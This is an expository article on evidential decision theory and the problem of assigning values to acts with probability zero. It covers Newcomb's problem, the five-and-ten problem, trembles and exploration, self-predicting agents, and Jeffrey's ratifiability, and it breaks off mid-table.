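# Infinitesimal probabilities and conditioning on probability-zero events in evidential decision theory

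## Evidential decision theory and acts with probability zero

Decision theorists study how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will result. They represent her degrees of belief as probabilities, called credences, and how much she wants each possible outcome as numbers called utilities. The usual advice is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This advice leaves open how to determine those probabilities, because an act can bear on the probability of an outcome either by causing it or by being a sign of it.

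Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Ahmed, who defends it in the short book *Evidential Decision Theory*, summarizes it as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." EDT's main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results, ignoring what the act is merely evidence for.

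EDT evaluates an act by how good the news of it would be, which depends on the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. In standard probability theory, these conditional probabilities are undefined if her credence that she will perform the act is zero. Yet she may need them, since she can hardly reject an act as worse than another if she cannot assign it a value.

### The two formulas and Newcomb's problem

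Let A be an act, and let the states S be mutually exclusive ways the rest of the world might be, detailed enough that A together with S settles everything the agent cares about. The evidential value of A is

V(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × U(A and S)

Here P(S given A) is her credence in S on the condition that she performs A, and U(A and S) is the utility of A and S together. In *Decision*, a later restatement of his theory, Jeffrey calls this quantity the desirability of A.

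Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies the formula to a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying, and −2 for failing without studying. So the value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, the value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, and she should study. If she had used a single probability of passing for both acts, not studying would have had the higher value, because it has the higher utility whether she passes or fails.

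Studying is a sign of passing because it helps cause it, so evidentialists and causalists give the student the same advice. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and the agent knows all this.

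| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is simply money, the evidential values are

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and an evidentialist takes one box.

A causalist keeps the shape of the formula and changes the probability in it:

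C(A) = sum over states S of P(S if A were done) × U(A and S)

The words "if A were done" stand for causal supposition, in which the agent imagines the act performed while holding fixed whatever it does not influence. Schwarz contrasts this with conditioning, using a historical example. If we condition on Germany having had nuclear weapons in 1944, we add this to what we know and conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, must have kept Hitler from using them. If we causally suppose it instead, we ask what would have happened had Germany had such weapons, and conclude that he would probably have used them.

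In Newcomb's problem the contents of the opaque box are already settled, and nothing the agent does now can influence them. Call her credence that the million is there p. It is the same p whichever act she imagines:

C(one box) = p × 1,000,000

C(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p. Causalists add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. Evidentialists answer that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. More important here than this dispute is that the causalist's calculation needs only p, while the evidentialist's needs a probability conditional on each act, including the one she rejects.

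### The ratio formula

The standard account of conditional probability is the ratio formula:

P(S given A) = P(S and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero

The proviso is needed because the ratio divides by P(A). If the agent gives A probability zero, she must also give "S and A" probability zero, since a conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. The ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined because every number gives zero when multiplied by zero. So P(S given A) has no value for any state S, and neither does V(A), which is a sum weighted by these probabilities. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, calls this "the zero denominator problem".

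The agent's other opinions do not determine the desirability of an act with probability zero. Jeffrey proves that for two incompatible propositions A and B, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their relative probabilities. Suppose A and B are her only options and she is certain of B. The weight on A is then zero, so she could assign A a very high or very low desirability without changing her overall expectation.

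It is easy to confuse this situation with another one, in which a zero does no damage. Make the predictor in Newcomb's problem infallible, and suppose the agent is 60% confident that she will take one box. Her credences are:

| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.6 | 0 |
| Takes two boxes | 0 | 0.4 |

The combination "two boxes and a million" has probability zero, but that zero is in the numerator, so P(million given two boxes) = 0/0.4 = 0 is still defined. V(two boxes) is 0 × 1,001,000 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 and V(one box) is 1,000,000, so the evidentialist prefers one box even more strongly than before. Philosophers disagree about whether she is right, though both sides can calculate these values. Some think that a completely reliable predictor settles the case for one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* instead endorses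 Howard Sobel's argument that complete reliability changes nothing, since the agent would still have done better by taking both.

If the agent is certain that she will take one box, the whole bottom row of the table becomes zero, and P(million given two boxes) is 0/0, which is undefined. This happens even with the 99% predictor. Her credences in the top row are then 0.99 and 0.01, but both entries in the bottom row are still zero, so the ratio formula still gives no value. The predictor may still be right about 99% of the people who take two boxes, but the agent can no longer recover that figure from her unconditional credences.

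Some versions of CDT also have this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula due to Brian Skyrms, in which the agent averages over hypotheses about the factors beyond her influence and, within each hypothesis, uses ordinary probabilities conditional on the act. Like the evidentialist's, these conditional probabilities are undefined if the act has probability zero. This matters when the act has chancy effects, but not in Newcomb's problem, where the act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff and the agent doesn't need conditional probabilities.

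### How an act comes to have probability zero

Jeffrey meant the probabilities in his formula to be the ones the agent holds before she decides. As she deliberates, the probability of the act she is settling on rises towards 1, but by then she has already compared her options. If every option starts with an intermediate probability, the formula gives each one a value. It gives no value to an act that has probability zero while she is still comparing, which can happen in at least four ways.

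An agent may give probability zero to an act because it knows how it works. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) considers a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. Given an accurate enough description of both, every act the agent will not take has probability zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), a survey of puzzles about agents who are part of the world they reason about, points out that ordinary Bayesian assumptions make this hard to avoid. A Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. What a given program outputs on a given input is a logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own program knows its own act. The survey adds that dropping logical omniscience does not remove the difficulty, since a more limited reasoner may still work out what it will do.

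If an agent knows that she is rational, she may be certain that she will always do what is best. When A is better than B, her credence that she will do B is then zero, and B no longer has the value that the comparison relied on. In *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, Pruss (2026) raises this oddity as an objection to both evidential and causal decision theory.

An act may have probability zero because the agent has observed something that rules it out. Bayesians update by conditionalization, so an agent who learns something gives it probability 1 and gives probability zero to whatever conflicts with it. In Hájek's example, someone who sees a die land on an odd number gives probability zero to its having landed on an even one. The ratio formula then gives no value even for the probability that it landed even given that it landed even, which one would expect to be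 1. The same can happen with acts if the agent sees conclusive evidence of what she will do, such as the announced forecast of a predictor she takes to be infallible.

Finally, there may be too many options for each to have positive probability. Suppose the agent can press a button at any instant in the next minute. At most two instants can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most ten can have a probability of 1/10 or more, and in general at most n can have a probability of 1/n or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Every positive real number is at least as large as 1/n for some n, so all the instants with positive probability could be arranged in a numbered list. No numbered list contains every instant in a minute. Hájek proves more generally that a real-valued probability function over an uncountable set of alternatives must leave uncountably many of them without positive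 probability. Unlike in the other three cases, the agent need not have made up her mind about anything, and she may well press the button at an instant to which she gave probability zero. Her credence of zero does not mean that she regards the act as impossible.

Hájek also gives an example suggesting that there are real conditional probabilities, given conditions of probability zero, for a better theory to capture. Someone throws an infinitely fine dart at the interval from 0 to 1, with no bias towards any part of it. Nearly everyone would say that if the dart lands on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it lands on 1/4 is one half, even though the probability of landing on either point is zero.

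### The five-and-ten problem

The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong if the agent just puts in some number for the missing value. The problem grew out of work on logic-based agents by Vladimir Slepnev and by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the theory of artificial agents. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein 2013) is an early written statement of it. The version for EDT below follows Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*.

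An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she cares only about money. Her world is deterministic, and she knows her own program, which computes V for each bill and takes the one with the higher V.

Suppose she is certain that she will take the $5. Her credences in "takes the $5 and gains $5" and "takes the $5" are both 1, so V($5) is 5. For the $10 bill, every term of the sum contains 0/0. Her program still needs a number to compare with 5, so it uses an arbitrary one, say 0. Since 5 is more than 0, she takes the $5. Her belief that she would take it was true, and she never tests her belief that the $10 would have brought her nothing.

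Other beliefs and other fillings give other results:

| The agent is certain she will take | V($5) | V($10) | She takes | Was she right about herself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 | 0 (filled in) | $5 | yes |
| $5 | 5 | 20 (filled in) | $10 | no |
| $10 | 0 (filled in) | 10 | $10 | yes |
| $10 | 20 (filled in) | 10 | $5 | no |

An agent who knows her own program cannot be wrong about what it will do, which rules out the second and fourth rows and leaves "always $5" and "always $10". In each, the agent's beliefs about her own conduct are correct, she does what her values favour, and nothing she could observe would count against her. Taylor describes them as two fixed points. Both are consistent with the answers of an imagined device that reports the agent's own probabilities accurately, but may return anything when the condition has probability zero.

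The agent who takes the $10 is no better informed than the one who takes the $5, since she too has a made-up value for the act she rejects, and it may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant imagine asking a person what would be going on if she took the $5, and she answers that she would have to be blind. Her answer does no harm, because the $5 is the worse bill. A made-up value does harm when it is too low and belongs to the better act, because it keeps the agent from the only experience that could correct it. An agent who never takes the $10 never sees what it pays, however many times she plays the game.

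The bad solution fails if she gives any positive probability q, however small, to taking the $10. She knows that whoever takes the $10 gains $10, so her credence in "takes the $10 and gains $10" is also q. Her probability of gaining $10 given that she takes it is then q/q = 1, so V($10) is 10 and she takes the $10. Taylor bases her own solution on this instability. The agent must be uncertain about the act itself, though. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent who is only 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

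In the logical version of the problem, nobody has to program the agent to fall back on a bad number. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5 I get x, and if I take 10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. It receives whichever amount it takes. In formal logic a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, much as a value conditional on an event of probability zero can be anything. So if the agent takes the 5, it is true that if it takes the 10 it gets 0, and equally true that if it takes the 10 it gets a million.

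Let G be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If there were a proof of G, the agent would find it if it searched long enough, and would take the $5. The first half of G would then be true because taking the $5 does yield $5, and the second half would be true because the agent does not take the $10. So if G is provable, G is true, and the agent's proof system is strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), any such system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. G is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The agent has derived the low value for the $10 by valid steps from true premises.

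That agent takes the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a proof, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that this asymmetry is a slight cheat. An agent that acts on the first informative proof it finds will take the $10 in a world this simple, because the genuine proofs are very short. If the world is harder to predict but has the same payoffs, the genuine proofs grow longer while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent may find a spurious one first. Fallenstein attributes the fault to comparing acts. An agent that needed only a proof that its chosen act reaches some fixed goal would be safe, since it would never have to reason about an act it does not take. But any agent that maximizes something, including an evidentialist, has to compare acts.

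### What a repair has to achieve

Any repair has to assign a value to the act with probability zero. Pruss (2026) observes in *More on wagers for the perfectly rational* that we can't say whether a dollar is better than an undefined value. An undefined value is therefore different from a very low one. The agent also can't solve the problem by ranking undefined acts below all others, because that amounts to assigning them a value of minus infinity, and an agent who expects to take the $5 would still take it.

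The value must also be correct, which is harder to ensure. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the inferior of two acts and will take the better one only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10. There is a one-in-a-million chance of a strike that sends the agent right, and the resulting damage reduces its payoff by 100. Going right has positive probability, so the conditional probabilities are all defined. But the agent goes right only when it is damaged, so V(right) = 10 − 100 = −90, while V(left) = 5. The agent therefore goes left, which is why only a damaged agent ever goes right. This is the self-confirming mistake of the five-and-ten problem, but here no act has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that undefined values were never the main problem. They think the problem is that conditioning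 on an act brings in facts about what could make the agent perform it, and that these facts have no place in an assessment of the act.

An evidentialist need not accept all of that diagnosis. Learning that it had just gone right really would be bad news for this agent, and EDT measures news value. Her better reply is that the agent needs to know how things would stand if it went right as a result of its deliberation. The −90 figure doesn't measure this, because it factors in a cosmic-ray strike.

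The right value also depends on which decision theory one wants to keep. Everyone agrees that the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem is worth 10, but there is no such agreement about the value of taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent is certain that she will take one box, and the predictor is 99% accurate, so her credence that the million is there is 0.99. A device that assigned two boxes the value 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000 would give the option a value, but it would be the causalist's value, and two boxes would beat one box by $1,000. To keep evidential decision theory, the device must assign two boxes 11,000.

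## Small positive probabilities for every act

The simplest repair is to give every available act a positive probability. The ratio formula then gives every act a value, and EDT needs no change. The small probabilities may come from error, since real agents occasionally do things they didn't intend, which game theorists call trembles. They may also come from design, if the agent's builder makes it take every act occasionally, which machine learning researchers call exploration.

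When Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for EDT in a blog post, Taylor replied with the five-and-ten problem. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) acknowledges that EDT's need to condition on the impossible is an important argument for CDT, and that he had left it out.

Trembles deal with the basic five-and-ten problem easily, since any positive probability of taking the $10 gives that bill its true value. Suppose the agent picks up the wrong bill with probability q, whichever bill she intends to take. Both bills then have their true values whatever she expects to do, so she takes the $10, and only the expectation that she will take it is consistent with what she does. Because q cancels out of the ratio, a chance of one in a trillion works as well as a chance of one in ten, and it costs her only $5 × q on average. (In Newcomb's problem it also matters when the error occurs,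 because a predictor who forecasts her decision may not foresee a slip that comes after it.)

### The appeal to imperfection

Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, starts from a perfectly rational agent, who has no chance of taking the worse of two acts, so the value of that act is undefined for the agent. He first suggests that this hardly matters to us, because we are imperfect and always have some chance of taking the worse act, even when it is much worse. But he finds this answer unsatisfying for two reasons.

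Even a quite imperfect person choosing between a donut and a year of torture may think she has zero chance of choosing the torture. The value of choosing the torture is then undefined, and it is hard to say why choosing the donut is rational. Pruss leaves open whether this is a good objection.

She could reply that the chance of her choosing torture is tiny but not zero, since she might misread the form or have a seizure while pointing at it. That is enough for the ratio formula. But her reason for rejecting torture now depends on what would be true if she chose it, and the most likely explanations of that choice are strange. Perhaps she misunderstood the offer, or perhaps she had just learned that a year of torture would save her child. In the second case, the news that she chose torture is much less bad than the news that someone will torture her for no reason. The formula's result therefore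 partly reflects whatever could have led her to choose torture.

Positive probabilities can also be justified without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski suggests that an agent can't plausibly know enough about what she will do to rule out an act before she has decided. This seems right for many human choices, but less so for the donut, or for a program that can read its own code. Demski came to doubt how much he could rely on the assumption. He had given several arguments that EDT and CDT give the same advice when compared fairly, and noticed that they all required every act to have positive probability. Thinking about cases where an act must have probability zero helped change his mind.

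Pruss's other reason concerns the statistician I. J. Good's theorem about the value of information. The theorem is usually interpreted to mean that, given certain independence conditions, a perfectly rational agent can expect to do at least as well with more information as with less. Suppose $10 is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door, and the agent may open one. She can expect $5 without further information, and $10 if someone truthfully tells her where the money is. In general, whatever the agent learns, she can still do what she would have done without learning it, so the best act in light of the information is at least as good as that one. This remains true when we average over everything she might learn.

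An imperfect agent has no such guarantee. Suppose she is contrary and, when told where the money is, opens the other door six times out of ten. She can expect only $4 with the information, and would have done better without it. Pruss therefore argues that we can learn something about rationality from Good's theorem only if we can make sense of what a perfectly rational agent would choose. But that agent chooses by comparing expected utilities. Once she learns where the money is, she has no chance of opening the wrong door, so the expected utility of opening it is undefined.

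A defender of trembles can recover part of this. Suppose the agent's only imperfection is a fixed probability q of taking an act at random, whatever she has learned. Her expected utility is then (1 − q) times that of the best choice plus q times the average over all the acts. Information can't lower the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so the theorem still holds for her. It can fail when errors depend on the information, as the contrary agent's do. Real errors often depend on it too, so this agent is also an idealization.

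Pruss grants that the theorem is still true as mathematics. In the doors example, one can calculate the $5 and the $10 from the probability of each location, without conditioning on which door the agent opens. The problem arises when an evidentialist interprets these figures as values conditional on her acts. Pruss thinks one could probably extend the theorem to a limiting case in which imperfect agents approach perfection, but he would prefer not to need this.

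### When the errors are unrepresentative

In the example of the two bills, the solution by trembles assumed that an agent who takes the $10 by mistake is $10 richer, like anyone else who takes it. This assumption does not hold in Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray case, where the agent takes the better act only when something has damaged it. They add that, conditional on taking the better act, the agent would pay a significant sum to have itself reset.

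Most agents could take the $10 either through a harmless slip or through a harmful malfunction. As an illustration, suppose an agent expects to take the $5. It has a chance a of taking the $10 through an ordinary slip, which costs nothing, and a chance b of taking it through a malfunction, which costs $100. Given that it takes the $10, the probability that it has malfunctioned is b/(a + b), so

V(take $10) = 10 − 100 × b/(a + b)

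The value of the $5 stays very close to 5, because the agent is nearly always working properly when it takes that bill. The $10 therefore looks worse than the $5 once malfunctions make up more than 5% of the cases where the agent takes the $10. Avoiding this requires at least 19 ordinary slips for every malfunction.

| Chance of an ordinary slip | Chance of a malfunction | Malfunctions as a share of cases | V(take $10) |
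|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | $9.90 |
| 19 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | $5.00 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | −$40 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | −$89 |
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100% | −$90 |

The agent gets more careful from one row to the next, but its chance of malfunctioning stays the same. As its ordinary slips disappear, the better act looks worse and worse. This is awkward for the appeal to imperfection, because an agent can go from the right answer to the wrong one by becoming more reliable.

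Different ways of adding a little noise to an agent's conduct can give different results, however small the noise is. In the formula, V(take $10) depends on the ratio of a to b, which doesn't change if we divide both by a thousand. Making the errors rarer therefore doesn't help if the mix of errors stays the same, which matters for proposals that let the error rate shrink to zero.

If an agent already expects to take the $10, nearly all the cases in which it does so are deliberate, so V(take $10) is close to 10, while the $5 is worth at most 5. The good solution to the five-and-ten problem is therefore always consistent with the agent's beliefs about itself. But the bad solution is also consistent whenever malfunctions exceed the 5% threshold, and an agent that starts out expecting to take the $5 then has no reason to change its choice.

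### Exploration by design

A designer who makes an agent explore can choose what causes the exceptional acts. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor lists exploration among the existing solutions to the five-and-ten problem, and mentions reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Suppose a random number generator makes the agent in the last illustration take the $10 with probability x, without damaging it. These harmless cases count along with the ordinary slips:

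V(take $10) = 10 − 100 × b/(a + b + x)

If the agent malfunctions once in a million choices and never slips, x has to be more than 19 in a million. After the agent switches to the $10, exploring the $5 at that rate costs it about a hundredth of a cent per choice. So in this example, deliberate exploration solves a problem that accidental error does not.

Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless call inducing uncertainty about what the agent will do unsatisfactory, and regard it as only a partial remedy. This is understandable, because the agent must sometimes take an act it knows to be worse just so it can keep assigning that act a value.

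In the comments on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, one reader proposed that an agent could get the benefit of exploring without actually exploring if it took any act to which its model of the world gives probability zero. An accurate model could then never give an act probability zero, because the agent would perform it. Someone replied that questions of the form "is the probability of this exactly 0?" lead to versions of the liar paradox. Consider an agent that takes act A if, and only if, its model gives A probability zero. If the model gives A probability zero, the agent takes A and the model was wrong. If the model gives A any higher probability, the agent certainly doesn't take A, so the probability should have been zero and the model was wrong again. An agent that searches for proofs can avoid this problem because it may fail to prove anything about the matter, but an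 agent that has an exact probability for everything cannot.

Demski often thinks of exploration as a milder rule of this kind, under which the agent refuses to take any act it is very confident it will take. Suppose it refuses whenever its confidence exceeds 99%, and otherwise takes the act it prefers. In a single choice, an agent that knows its own credences still can't predict itself correctly, because it will definitely take its preferred act if its confidence is 99% and definitely won't if its confidence is 99.1%. The rule works better over a long series of choices, where an agent that learns from its own record could keep its confidence near 99%. It would then really be exploring, since it would do something else about once in a hundred choices.

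Exploration does little harm when the worst possible outcome is losing $5, but it could be disastrous in Demski's Scary Door problem. An agent thinks there is some chance that doors of a certain red colour conceal monsters that will destroy the universe if disturbed. It cannot find out from outside whether they do. If it knew the doors were safe, it would sometimes have good reasons to open one.

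Suppose the agent gives the monsters a probability of 10%, and its exploration rule makes it open one red door in a hundred. After it has passed a hundred red doors, there is a 63% chance that it has opened at least one, and so about a 6% chance that it has destroyed the universe. A lower rate of exploration only postpones this. If the agent opens one door in a million, it reaches the same 63% after a million doors.

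The agent has a defined value for opening a red door, but it is extremely low, which is correct given what the agent believes. Exploration makes the agent open red doors anyway. But an agent that never opens one may never find out that they are all harmless, and may keep missing whatever is behind them. A designer can't guarantee that the agent will eventually learn the best way to behave while also having it always do what is best by its present beliefs, because the guarantee requires letting it take such risks.

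The five-and-ten problem doesn't seem to involve this conflict, because the agent already knows what each bill is worth and has nothing to learn by taking the $5. If exploration were the only way to give the rejected bill a value, an agent that chose reliably between the bills would also have to open red doors occasionally. This is a good reason to look for a repair that supplies the value without requiring the agent to perform the act.

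### Agents that predict their own actions

One option is to put the small probabilities in the agent's beliefs rather than its behavior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) do this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a mathematical theory of agents that regard themselves as part of the world. Such an agent spreads its credence over many hypotheses, called universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's observations and to its actions. The agent updates on its own action as well as on what it observes next, so its action can be evidence about which universe it lives in, including how similar agents will behave.

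The agent plans by evidential conditioning. From its combined beliefs it extracts the probability of each next observation given the history so far and a possible action. It then looks for the policy, a rule for what to do after each possible history, with the highest expected reward under these probabilities. The search covers every policy, including those that take actions the agent is certain it won't take, and probabilities conditional on those actions would be undefined. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's beliefs contain a "grain of uncertainty", which means that every finite history of actions and observations has a probability above zero. They point out that this is easy to arrange by including in the agent's beliefs one universe in which everything happens at random.

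This ensures that the values exist, though not that they are correct. Here is an illustration with the two bills. Let w be the agent's credence that it lives in an orderly universe and takes the $10, which pays $10. Let r be its credence that it lives in the random universe and takes the $10, which there pays $0, $1, $5 or $10 with equal probability, or $4 on average. If these are the only ways in which it might take the $10, then

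V($10) = (10w + 4r)/(w + r)

If w is zero, V($10) is 4. The agent then prefers the $5 bill, which it is nearly certain will pay $5, and so makes the old mistake even though every value is defined. V($10) is above 5 only if r is less than five times w. So besides including the random universe among its hypotheses, the agent must give enough credence to orderly universes in which it takes the better act.

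Experience helps with part of this problem. The random universe gives each orderly round a probability of only 1/8 (one of two bills and one of four payoffs), so an agent that plays repeatedly soon shifts its credence to universes that predict better. But if the agent also considers an orderly universe in which the $10 bill pays nothing, it never observes any evidence against that universe as long as it keeps taking the $5.

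Meulemans and colleagues describe this trap in their review of earlier work on agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. Such an agent may be convinced that any departure from its present policy would be catastrophic, and may never find out that it is wrong, even if it perfectly predicts everything that actually happens. The new agents seem vulnerable to the same trap. Their predictions converge to the truth if their initial beliefs give some weight to the universe they are in, but this result concerns histories that actually occur and doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about what would follow an action the agent never takes.

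The grain of uncertainty can also disappear in the long run. If the agent settles on a fixed policy and learns to predict itself perfectly, the probabilities of its other actions approach zero. The paper describes this final state as the limit of a sequence of belief states that each contain a grain of uncertainty. It defines the missing conditional probabilities as the limits of those in the sequence, and calls the result a "conditional completion".

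It applies this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In each belief state in the sequence, an agent gives probability 1 − δ to both cooperating and δ to both defecting, where δ is a small positive number that gets smaller from one state to the next. The probability that the other agent defects, given that this one does, is δ/δ = 1 in every state, so it is also 1 in the limit. Defecting is therefore worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2, so both agents cooperate.

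A different sequence of beliefs would have led to a different choice. Suppose the agent had instead assigned probability δ to defecting while the other cooperates. As δ goes to zero, its beliefs would approach the same certainty that both cooperate, but defecting would be worth 3, so the agent would prefer it.

When the paper turns to equilibria in which the agents know each other's policies, it settles such questions with a further probability distribution, which represents how the agents' policies may depend on one another. Call the true distribution T and this further one F, and mix them in the proportions (1 − δ)T + δF. If T gives an action probability zero, then only F contributes to its probability in the mixture, and the probability of an observation given the action is

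δF(action and observation) / δF(action) = F(observation given action)

As with the bills, the small number cancels, so the value of an action the agent never takes depends entirely on F. The theory doesn't derive F from the agent's experience, so someone has to specify it using what they know about how the agents are related, such as whether they share genes or run the same program.

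## Jeffrey's ratifiability and the gap between deciding and doing

In the repairs described so far, a small chance of error gives the rejected act a value without changing what EDT recommends. Jeffrey used errors to change the recommendation. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) reports that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that his own theory sometimes recommended the wrong act. But he did not want to become a causalist, because he thought it a great merit of his theory that it used no causal notions. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed a way for an evidentialist to take both boxes without mentioning causes.

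Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* traces much of the idea to the philosopher Ellery Eells. Eells argued that a rational agent's beliefs and desires determine her choice, and that a predictor can only be reliable by tracking them. Once she knows her own beliefs and desires, taking one box gives her no further evidence about the forecast. The million is then equally probable whichever act she considers, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because it relies on something the agent can feel before she acts. Jeffrey gave the agent's decision the role that Eells gave her beliefs and desires.

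### Ratifiable decisions

Jeffrey treats deciding and doing as separate events. An agent may decide to take one box and then take both, perhaps because her hand slips. Changing her mind does not count as a slip, since the decision is her final one. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) quotes Jeffrey's motto: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." A decision is ratifiable if, on the supposition that the agent has finally made it, no other performance would be better news than the one she decided on.

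In Sobel's exact version, a decision to do A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B,

V(A given a decision to do A) ≥ V(B given a decision to do A)

The value on the right is the usual evidential sum, with the decision added to the condition:

V(B given a decision to do A) = sum over states S of P(S given B and a decision to do A) × U(B and S)

The agent first discards every act that isn't ratifiable, and then takes whichever of the remaining acts has the highest expected utility.

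Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts the agent's decision, is right 99% of the time, and knows nothing about slips. If she has decided on one box, the probability of the million is 0.99 whichever performance follows:

V(one box given a decision to take one) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

V(two boxes given a decision to take one) = 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000

If she has decided on two boxes, the probability of the million is 0.01:

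V(one box given a decision to take two) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

V(two boxes given a decision to take two) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent who has decided to take one box would rather learn that she had taken both, so only the decision to take both is ratifiable. Jeffrey thus reaches the causalist's answer using only conditional probabilities.

An evidentialist who is happy to take one box will see no reason to accept this rule, because following it leads her to expect $11,000 when she could have expected $990,000. The argument for the rule appeals to what she will know once she has decided. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes an agent who reaches for a black box while almost certain, correctly, that a white box holds far more money. She opens the black box even though she knows that her choice has no influence on the contents. The post concedes that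 this example won't persuade anyone who is convinced that one-boxing is right.

### Why the calculation needs slips

Two of the four values above belong to an agent who decides on one thing and does another. One of them relies on this ratio:

P(million given two boxes and a decision to take one) = P(million and two boxes and a decision to take one) / P(two boxes and a decision to take one)

Let d be the agent's credence that she will decide on one box, and q the chance that she slips after deciding. If slips have nothing to do with the forecast, the ratio is (d × q × 0.99)/(d × q) = 0.99. The chance of a slip cancels, as it did with the two bills. But if she cannot slip, q is zero and the ratio is undefined. Given the decision to take one box, one-boxing still has a value of $990,000, but two-boxing has no defined value to compare it with, so we cannot tell whether the decision is ratifiable.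 To apply Jeffrey's test to an agent who always does what she decides, we would have to make q infinitesimal or give the conditional probability a value that doesn't come from a ratio.

The agent also needs a positive credence d in the decision she is testing. Someone certain that she will decide on two boxes can confirm that this decision is ratifiable, but she cannot work out what is wrong with deciding on one. Skyrms shows that such certainty arises easily. An agent who knows that she will maximize causal expected utility, and how she would break ties, is certain that she will perform a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem she is therefore certain that she will take both boxes. The conflict between EDT and CDT disappears for her, but only because the evidential value of taking one box is undefined.

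Jeffrey's rule has the same problem with unrepresentative errors as the simpler appeal to trembles. In the five-and-ten problem, the decision to take the $5 is not ratifiable if the agent could take the $10 through a harmless slip, but it is ratifiable if she could take the $10 only through a harmful malfunction.

Skyrms gives a definition that does without slips. The agent conditions on A, uses the result to update her credences about the states she cannot influence, and then evaluates every act with those same credences:

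U(B given A) = sum over states K of P(K given A) × U(B and K)

A is ratifiable if no alternative B has a higher U(B given A) than A itself has. Only A needs a positive probability. In Newcomb's problem this again gives $991,000 for two boxes on the supposition that the agent takes one. But someone must first identify the states that the agent's acts don't influence, which is a causal judgement. Skyrms remarks that anyone who has made this judgement can find the right act more simply by maximizing causal expected utility. Joyce (2006) similarly concludes in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that the valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly presuppose causal decision theory. So an evidentialist who wants to avoid causal notions has to rely on slips between deciding and doing.

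### A predictor who foresees slips

In a variant of this case, the predictor instead forecasts what the agent will actually do, including any slips, with the same 99% accuracy. If she decides to take one box but slips and takes both, the predictor has probably foreseen the slip and left the opaque box empty.

| Decision | Performance | Value if the predictor forecasts decisions | Value if the predictor forecasts performances |
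|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One box | Two boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |
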